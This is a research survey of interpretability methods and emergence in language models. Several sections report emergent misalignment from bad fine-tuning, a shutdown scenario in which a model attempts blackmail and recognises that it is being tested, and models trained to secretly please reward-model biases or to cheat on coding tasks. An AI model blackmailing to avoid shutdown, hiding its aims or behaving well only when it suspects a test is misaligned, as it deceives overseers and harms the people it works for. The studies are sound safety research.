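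Guessing would give 25% on MMLU, so a score near 0% means a run did not learn to answer in the required format. The clusters therefore mostly reflect whether runs learned the format, rather than what they knew about the subjects. A grammar task gives a clearer case of two different solutions. Six-layer models had to turn statements into questions after training only on examples that fitted both of two possible rules. On sentences where the rules gave different answers, most runs consistently applied the correct rule and some consistently applied the wrong one.

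### Averaging over data

A loss curve is an average over many kinds of text. If a model learns a hundred skills abruptly but at different times, the average can still fall smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss curve in two ways to look for such changes. They followed each token separately, and they divided each change in a token's loss among directions in the space of the model's weights. To a first approximation, the share of direction b is

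(b · gradient of the token's loss) × (b · change in the weights)

If movement along one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.3 while movement along another raises it by 0.2, the ordinary loss curve shows only a fall of 0.1. The POLCA method uses directions in which the loss has the greatest curvature and adds a correction for that curvature. It then groups tokens whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

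The researchers tried this on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some output digits require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the highest share of carry tokens in any group was 51%, hardly better than chance, since two random digits produce a carry 45% of the time. With POLCA, the highest share was 97%. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, the groups corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

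These results show that a smooth average can hide the learning of a specific skill. They are weaker evidence that the learning was abrupt. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a point, however gentle. They report that 36% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after the ordinary loss had levelled off, but this number depends on when the point occurs, not on how sharp the acceleration is. The method also needs closely spaced checkpoints, and so far the researchers have used it only on small models.

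### Thresholds in the loss

In the best-known reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues changed the horizontal axis to pre-training loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and found that test scores followed nearly the same curve for all three sizes. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

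For MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. It also remained with the Brier score, the continuous metric that had removed LaMDA's jumps in Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Du and colleagues point out that it can improve before a model has learned anything about the questions. If each of four options is correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 1.5 on average, while a model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so only scores below 0.75 count as progress.

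This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring does not explain every threshold, but it covers only the two exams. Du and colleagues scored the maths problems by exact match after several steps of written working, so the ten-token arithmetic could account for much of the flat stretch there. Learning the multiple-choice format could explain the exam results, but less convincingly, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Scores also climbed gradually, rather than leaping, once the loss was below 2.2. That figure applies only to Du and colleagues' data and tokeniser.

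### A transition in a very small model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a jump that would appear in a small model and without a logarithmic axis. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time, using five random seeds, and analysed text the model generated during training. Around steps 230 to 250 of 600, several measures changed together. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply. The ordinary loss curves showed nothing unusual.

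The result answers the objection about logarithmic axes, and it is unlikely to be an accident because it appeared in all five runs. Hong and Hong used several continuous measures, so they also regard the result as an answer to Schaeffer and colleagues, but this is less convincing. A word counts as correct only if every character is right, which is exact match applied to single words. The model also always wrote the most probable character, so a tiny change in two probabilities could change the text.

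Hong and Hong's main statistical measure adds little independent evidence. They cut the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and misspelled words in each, and divided the variance of each count by its mean. The ratio began near 1 for correct words and well below 1 for misspelled ones, and by the end of training the two had swapped. But if each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for misspelled ones. Better spelling alone would therefore produce the swap, since raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the ratios from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9. Plotting the probability of each correct character over time would be a better test of whether anything changed abruptly. Hong and Hong also measured only generated text, so it is unknown whether the model's internal representations changed at the same time.

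### What activations can add

Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which of the others reflect a change in a model's mechanisms. Test scores alone can't settle this, because a new mechanism and the steady improvement of an old one could produce the same curve.

Recordings of a model's internals can help distinguish a real jump from one created by the choice of metric. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that capabilities appear sharply even in the probability of the correct token, and that the jumps occur when the model abruptly learns particular attention patterns. Patching a small set of attention heads brought out a capability before it would have appeared on its own. This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, and no choice of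 metric could produce this result unless those heads had a real effect. Internal measurements can also show that a mechanism formed gradually behind a sudden improvement in test results, as in grokking.

A display of activations can make gradual change look sudden if it applies a threshold of its own. Many feature dictionaries, for example, use JumpReLU, which sets a feature's activation to 0 unless its input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the input rises from 0.7 to 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 over four checkpoints, the display shows 0, 0, 1.1 and 1.3. The feature seems to appear at the third checkpoint, although its input grew by the same amount each time. A lens grid that shows only the top word can also change abruptly when one word narrowly overtakes another, as can a pruned graph when a node's influence passes the cut-off. Researchers can check for an artefact by plotting the underlying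 value (the feature's input, the word's probability or the node's influence) across all the checkpoints.

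## Untrained behaviour in finished models

To study emergence in the first sense, rather than the sudden jumps of the second, researchers ask whether a finished model does something that nobody trained it to do, and how. They often get the first hint from a display, as they did for rhyme planning from the graph for "rabbit". In the three cases here, researchers read something unexpected from a model's activations, then changed the activations to test whether the model was using it.

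### The board in Othello-GPT

Othello is played on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each move was a single token for a square, and the training data contained neither the rules nor a picture of the board.

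After training on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the model was trained without any games that opened on square C5, which make up a quarter of the game tree.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations at one layer. The probes' predictions can be drawn together as a board. The table shows the range of the probes' error rates across the eight layers, both for the trained model and for a randomly initialised copy used as a baseline.

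| Model probed | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Probes on the untrained network do better than that, so even this network preserves some information about the moves. But the two-layer probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on the untrained network, so it is unlikely that the probe computes the board state by itself. A PCA plot of the probes' weights is much weaker evidence. It arranged the squares roughly in the board's grid, but the weights from the untrained network also formed a grid, though a more jumbled one.

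An accurate drawing of the board shows that the model contains the information, but the model might not use it to choose moves. To test this, Li and colleagues adjusted the activation at the last position in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They repeated the change at each layer from layer 4 onwards, because the next layer could otherwise restore the old value. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it predicted.

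Editing the activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 in 1,000 positions from legal play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 in another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach. The second result is especially convincing because the model can't have learned from its training games which moves usually follow an impossible position.

The same intervention also produces a new visualisation, the latent saliency map. It colours each square by how much the probability of the predicted move falls when the researchers change that square's state in the activations. Unlike an attention map, it therefore shows effects on the output. The squares that make the move legal stand out in the model trained on random games, while many others also do in the model trained on championship games, which makes sense because experts choose moves for strategic reasons.

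### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially non-linear because linear probes did so badly, but this result turned out to depend on their labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a follow-up by Nanda and others, labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player moving. With these labels, linear probes were highly accurate by layer 4, and interventions on single squares again changed the predicted moves.

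To see why the labels matter so much, suppose one direction has the value +1 if a square holds the current player's disc and −1 if it holds the opponent's. Then +1 means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's turns. A linear probe for black and white has to give this direction a single fixed weight, which is right on only half of the turns. The probe can still recognise empty squares. A probe that always recognised them but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, close to the error rates in the table.

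The black-and-white labels were a natural choice because people usually see the board that way. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the model instead alternates between the two players' perspectives as the game goes on. The first set of probes would have supported the correct conclusion that the activations represent the board, but also a wrong conclusion about how they represent it.

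### World model or local rules

Whether this counts as a world model depends partly on how the term is defined. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes maintaining an up-to-date internal representation of the board from relying on superficial statistics about moves, and considers Othello-GPT strong evidence for the former. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticises the earlier probing method but supports its conclusion. It trains models from seven families, including T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and compares their representations using tools first developed to align the vocabularies of different languages. Similar representations across models suggest that the structure is not specific to one architecture, but all the models saw the same kind of data, so shared statistics about moves could also contribute to the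 similarity.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the board, to find neurons that follow simple rules. One such rule might be that a move to an empty C4 is legal if D4 holds an opponent's disc and E4 holds one of the player's own. The paper also describes the model as working in two steps, first updating its representation of the board and then using it to predict legal moves.

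The two accounts are compatible, because local rules can read from a board and also help to update it. The impossible positions don't decide between them, because a collection of rules that each check one line of squares would handle such a position without ever having seen it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of the model, although a single layer has little room to replay a game move by move. At least in that version, the board probably comes from many shortcuts applied at once. The interventions are therefore evidence that the model uses a board, but not that it applies the rules of Othello through a general procedure, as a program would.

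### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code as the answers. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance by praising dictators. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the fine-tuning prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

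At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's features before and after such fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features for the model's middle layer and proceeded in four steps:

1. They ran 44 prompts through the original model and through nine models fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.
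2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features.
3. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They examined the texts that activate these ten features and gave each a label.

The most effective feature was tenth in the ranking, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". It is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in this feature's activation alone perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study.

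The ranking in the first step would have shown only that fine-tuning made certain features more active. Most such features seem to have little to do with harm. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) classified by hand the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in several other models. Most of them concerned things like prompt structure or single tokens. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay had risen in all the models, while features for refusal and empathetic language had fallen.

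Steering showed that some of the features can cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues selected the ten features because they could produce misalignment in the original model, so this result was expected. Suppressing misalignment in the fine-tuned models is better evidence, because it suggests that misalignment in those models depends on the same directions.

Wang and colleagues steered with all 1,000 candidate features before interpreting the final ten, so labels could not influence the selection. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* used its hand-made categories to choose about 30 features per model for steering, so it could have missed an effective feature with an unpromising description.

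Even in the OpenAI study, the name "toxic persona" makes the explanation sound simpler than it is. Six of the ten features relate to sarcasm or something close to it. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models showed the same mixture of bad behaviours that steering with any single feature produced.

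The toxic persona feature may still be useful as a warning. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature's activation had risen substantially, although the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the audit was easy because they already knew which behaviour to look for. But when they ranked features on the fine-tuning data instead of the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100.

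### A shared direction, for some training data

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the harmful ones. Nadaf tested this idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran the model on the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional persona subspace for each of four domains, including code. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, where 1 means identical subspaces, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

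Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing this subspace from the residual stream. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The random controls make this a strong result, but the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was trained on. Part of the drop may therefore have occurred because the fine-tuning failed, rather than because the removal kept its effects from spreading.

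Other researchers had proposed in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful data all end up with nearly the same misalignment direction. One obtains this direction by subtracting a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this holds only for similar kinds of data:

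| Model | Fine-tuning data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The last row suggests that the format of the data accounts for much of the difference, since the content is the same. When the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, misalignment increased. Nadaf reports a similarity of 0.90 between separately fine-tuned models, against 0.11 for a null model. This does not contradict the other results, because all of Nadaf's fine-tuned models had learned from bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) finds a partial overlap in a smaller Qwen model. Three important attention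 heads were in the same locations in three fine-tuned versions, and activations from these heads in one version could partly replace those in another.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* also disputes the persona explanation. It measures how far a test prompt lies from the centre of the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations, and finds that closer prompts lead to more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averages −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it is based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and on the best layer for each model. The trend is absent in models that are only prompted to act as an evil character. Li, Dai and colleagues take this to rule out a complete switch of persona. That seems right, but a persona feature could still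 become more active on prompts that resemble the training data, which would fit both sets of findings.

### How abrupt is it?

A 2025 study of small fine-tuned models reported that misalignment forms in a sudden transition. The evidence included a sharp turn in the path of the model's adapter, the small set of weights that fine-tuning changes. To measure the turn at step t, one takes the cosine similarity between the adapter vector's movement from step t back to step t − 5 and its movement from step t on to step t + 5. The similarity is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it turns back on itself.

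Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the measurement on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while alternating between harmful and sound financial advice. The plot peaked at about step 200 in the first harmful phase but not in the two later phases, and across training the measure did not consistently follow the rate of misaligned answers. The later phases make it doubtful that the peak was connected to misalignment forming, although the first phase alone would have suggested that it was.

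Rao and colleagues also traced an artefact in the model's behaviour to answer length. Training on 40 examples of sound advice seemed to cure the model, and further harmful training no longer misaligned it. But the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues had reported a similarly quick cure for GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code, and it would be worth checking whether length played a part there.

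The usual score could also produce a jump. A judge model rates each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 and is reasonably coherent. Nadaf notes that the judge used only about ten values, so the rate mostly reflects how often it gave one number. On this score, Nadaf's models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on the same code framed as teaching material. Betley and colleagues had used the teaching version as a control, so their control did not work in this smaller model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark study, concludes that models with similar overall rates can behave very differently, and recommends measuring separate behaviours.

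### "Fake" and "fictional" in a blackmail test

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues began their audits with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, rather than with features. They applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test where the model, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day.

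While the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The readout alone gives reasonable grounds to suspect that the model recognised the situation as artificial, but not enough to tell whether this affected its decision or whether the words simply described an unlikely story.

To find out, the researchers removed the directions for 28 tokens related to testing and artificiality across the middle layers, and ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times:

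| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that it is being tested | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Recognising the test therefore seems to be one reason the model behaves well in it. It is not the only reason, because the model still refused in 93% of runs with ablation, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda raises a simpler explanation. Removing the directions might just stop the model from writing words like "test", and the changed text would then change its later reasoning. He still expects some real effect, because without ablation the model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test. This argument has modest statistical support. About 52 of the runs without ablation didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail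 at the rate seen with ablation, about four of these runs should have included an attempt, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. But these runs may have come mainly from versions of the scenario that rarely lead to blackmail. Removing 28 unrelated directions would be a useful further control.

The choice of words also matters here. The researchers selected the 28 tokens by hand from those that ranked in the top 20 somewhere in these same six prompts. A narrower list might have had less effect, and a broader one might have damaged the model's reasoning. In another experiment, they tried the measurement on a much larger scale, using a score that compared two words, "fictional" and "simulation", with 100 unrelated words. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the score on all 11 test suites, significantly on eight. But only ten of 16 evaluations scored higher than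 ordinary conversations, so the score is a poor guide to any single case.

The lens also corrected a misleading label for one sparse-autoencoder feature. The feature seemed to represent scientific prose because the texts that most strongly activated it were technical passages about subjects such as neutron capture. The lens decoded its direction as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the passages turned out to include hoaxes and April Fools' papers. Suppressing the feature in the blackmail test reduced the runs in which the model mentioned a test from 28 of 50 to 10 of 50, which is consistent with a feature for fakery.

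In a separate, better-controlled experiment, researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. Its dishonesty score on uninterrupted tasks fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although the training included no honest answers to those tasks. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" also became more common in the readout. Removing 176 related directions raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal left the original model at 0.25. If the removal had caused general damage, it would probably have affected both models. On a second benchmark, which tested deceptive roles, the removal undid only part of the improvement and made the original model worse.

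### "Reward" and "bias" on ordinary prompts

The other audits of deliberately misaligned models report readouts but no ablations. One of these models had learned that the reward models used in its training had certain biases, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and to satisfy those biases without telling the user. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens, even for unrelated questions such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a version of the model without this hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither in the misaligned model.

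The comparison makes it very likely that the special training put these words there. But the researchers already knew the hidden aim when they counted the two words that matched it, and other words, such as "assistant" and "chat", were more frequent. Someone who didn't know what to look for might have missed them. Nanda is still very impressed, because earlier teams of auditors had to work hard to find this aim. He also warns that narrow training can make a model represent its training topic all the time, in which case the words would show what the model had learned about, not what it was trying to do.

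Results from a second model give some support to that warning. The model was first trained on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. It then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning and became more broadly misaligned. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of its answers, while a baseline model showed almost none. These words were already common before reinforcement learning, which made them more frequent. Such readouts can therefore appear before a model has learned to cheat. For the reward-pleasing model, a direct test would be to remove the directions for "reward" and "bias" and count how many of its recipes still contain chocolate.

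## Testing what a picture suggests

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict whether a scene was emotional. It had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers who study neural networks often make similar false discoveries. It uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that still returns an explanation when run on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

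The paper's demonstration uses a BERT with random weights, which cannot have learned anything about films. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and computed principal components at each layer. They drew a grid with one cell for each layer and component, and coloured the cells whose components correlated with the reviewer's opinion at p < 0.05. Some components met this threshold, and a probe trained on the same activations predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative better than chance.

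### Fifty coloured cells by chance

A p-value below 0.05 means that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong less than 5% of the time. So in a grid of 1,000 cells with no real correlations, about 50 will be highlighted. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00005 and limits the chance of even one false positive in the whole grid to about 5%. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 passes the ordinary threshold, but the corrected one requires about 0.23. The researchers deliberately left out the correction and don't expect the weak correlations in the random BERT to remain significant with it.

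Every plot a researcher looks at counts as a test. A researcher who plots 12 layers with three projections and five ways of colouring the points has seen 180 plots, even if only the best one appears in the paper.

Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't help with the probe. Suppose a probe on a random network classifies 65% of 1,000 sentences correctly. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the result is more than nine standard errors above chance and would remain significant after any reasonable correction. The activations do contain information about the reviewer's opinion, because random layers still carry traces of words such as "terrible", but this doesn't show that the network has computed the opinion.

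*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or uncorrected tests | The coloured cells in the random BERT |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly | Linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT |
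| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two circuits in a Llama model with three edges in common |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measured quantity is not what the claim is about | Probe accuracy as evidence that a network computes sentiment |

More data and proper corrections reduce estimation error, and comparisons with untrained networks expose many mismatches. Non-identifiability is harder to deal with, because when two explanations predict the same results for one kind of measurement, collecting more of those measurements can't distinguish them. Researchers then need a different kind of measurement for which the explanations predict different results.

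### Randomised weights

The easiest test is to redraw the picture for a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's answer. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3 with random ones, layer by layer starting at the output, and redrew the maps each time.

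Randomising the network's weights changed maps based on the plain gradient and maps from a method called GradCAM. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that uses no model or training data. Such a map can outline a bird clearly because the photograph contains the bird's outline.

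Other maps changed in ways that were hard to see. With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. The map's rank correlation with the original stayed high when they compared only the pixels' absolute values, but fell to about zero when they included the signs. A display of absolute values alone would hide this change, but separate colours for positive and negative values could reveal it.

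In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros.

Whether a method passes the test can depend on the images, however. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. The maps from Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and differed from those of a random network, so the method passed. In a picture with a single object, a good map and a bad one may both highlight it. Failing the test therefore shows that a map was uninformative for that task, but the method may still be useful for others.

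### Choosing a null model

Complete randomisation is only one possible null model. Each alternative destroys something different and so answers a different question:

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | Would any network of this design give the same picture? |
| Layers random, token vectors trained | What the model knows about single tokens | Do the layers add anything? |
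| Activations rotated at random | All distances and angles | Do individual neurons or coordinates matter? |
| Labels shuffled | The activations themselves | Is the pattern related to the label? |
| Early checkpoint | Architecture and some of the training | Did the pattern form later? |

A badly chosen null model can be worthless. Rotating the data, for example, preserves every distance, so the clusters in a PCA plot would remain whether or not they meant anything.

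To turn the comparison into a significance test, researchers run the same analysis on several random copies of the network:

p = (1 + copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (1 + number of copies)

If the trained model beats all 20 random copies, p is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 copies, p can be as low as 0.0099. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used 100 copies to test three well-known kinds of probe. Probes for sentiment did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on random copies only in the middle layers.

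The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. It explained about 45% of the variance from the token vectors alone, before any layer had processed them, and still explained about 38% after the null model's random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so they add some geographic information, but most of it was already in the token vectors. Those vectors are also a product of training, so the model does have geographic knowledge, and the null model shows where it is.

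These comparisons can take little compute, because most of them don't require training the language model. They are only a minimum test, but the average scores of sparse-autoencoder features often fail it. Beating a random network shows that training affected the picture, but not what the model learned.

### New prompts and fixed predictions

A pattern that beats every null model may still occur only on the prompts that revealed it. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, based on sentences in which one person gives something to another. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked the head on 150 passages of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

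New prompts make a stronger test if the researcher predicts the result first. A prediction written down in advance counts as one test, no matter how many plots the researcher examined before making it, so it needs no statistical correction for those earlier plots. It should also be specific enough to fail, like the prediction that a particular attention head will attend most to the foreign city in a list of five. Psychologists adopted preregistration, which means publishing such predictions before collecting the data, after many of their results failed to replicate.

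Exploring first is still legitimate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, from its demands. The problem is presenting the plot that suggested a hypothesis as the evidence for it.

### Interventions and redundant pathways

Interventions are the strongest of these tests, because they can show that a model uses what a picture displays. They can also miss something important. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, a network with input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal units that both copy it:

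A = X, B = X, Y = 1 if A or B is 1, and otherwise 0

Setting either unit A or unit B to zero changes nothing, because the other still delivers the signal. A researcher who removes one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although setting both to zero always makes the output 0. Similarly, later components in large models can make up for a missing one, which researchers call the hydra effect.

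Because of the same redundancy, a circuit with only A, one with only B, and one with both all reproduce the network's output perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between the first two. Such ties may be one reason why circuit extraction gives unstable results.

A different intervention does settle it. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which a circuit containing only B can't explain. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A. The intervention to try is obvious in this example, but in a large model, a backup pathway may be active only in some contexts, so nobody knows in advance which intervention will expose it.

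### The subspace illusion

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network small enough to calculate by hand. It copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal. The unit h₁ contains x but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

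Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the activation from a run on 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the patch adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂, changing (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had replaced h₃. The intervention produces the expected output, but only by giving h₂ a value that it never takes on any real input.

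Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using texts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the model has to predict "Mary". Part of the model's mechanism for this task records which of the two names came first. They searched for this record using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They ran DAS once in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and once in the residual stream after that layer.

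| Patched activation | Preference for the right name removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on its output. The part of a direction that lies in those dimensions is inert. If the direction is genuine, removing its inert part should make no difference, but here doing so eliminated most of the effect. One direction in the MLP also has a much larger effect than replacing the whole MLP activation, which is suspicious.

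In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They think the effect reflects how networks spread information over many neurons. They also argue that the test with the inert part rejects genuine directions. They calculate that patching h₃ without its inert part in the small network gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

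That figure depends on how one does the patching. Wu and colleagues leave the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length. Replacing the activation's entire component along that part instead gives an output of 5, but it also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because this network's output depends on a single direction in the hidden layer. Either way, the test can't distinguish the two directions in the small network, so Wu and colleagues are right that it isn't a general test for illusions.

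They also regard a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as a failed search, and point out that the preference measure can mislead. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and an intervention lowers it to 0.5025, half of the preference is gone, but the answer is the same. In GPT-2, though, the average preference was about 33 to 1, so losing 46.7% of it leaves roughly 6.5 to 1. This is a substantial drop, and Makelov and colleagues note that three such components together could change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may not work for any other fact.

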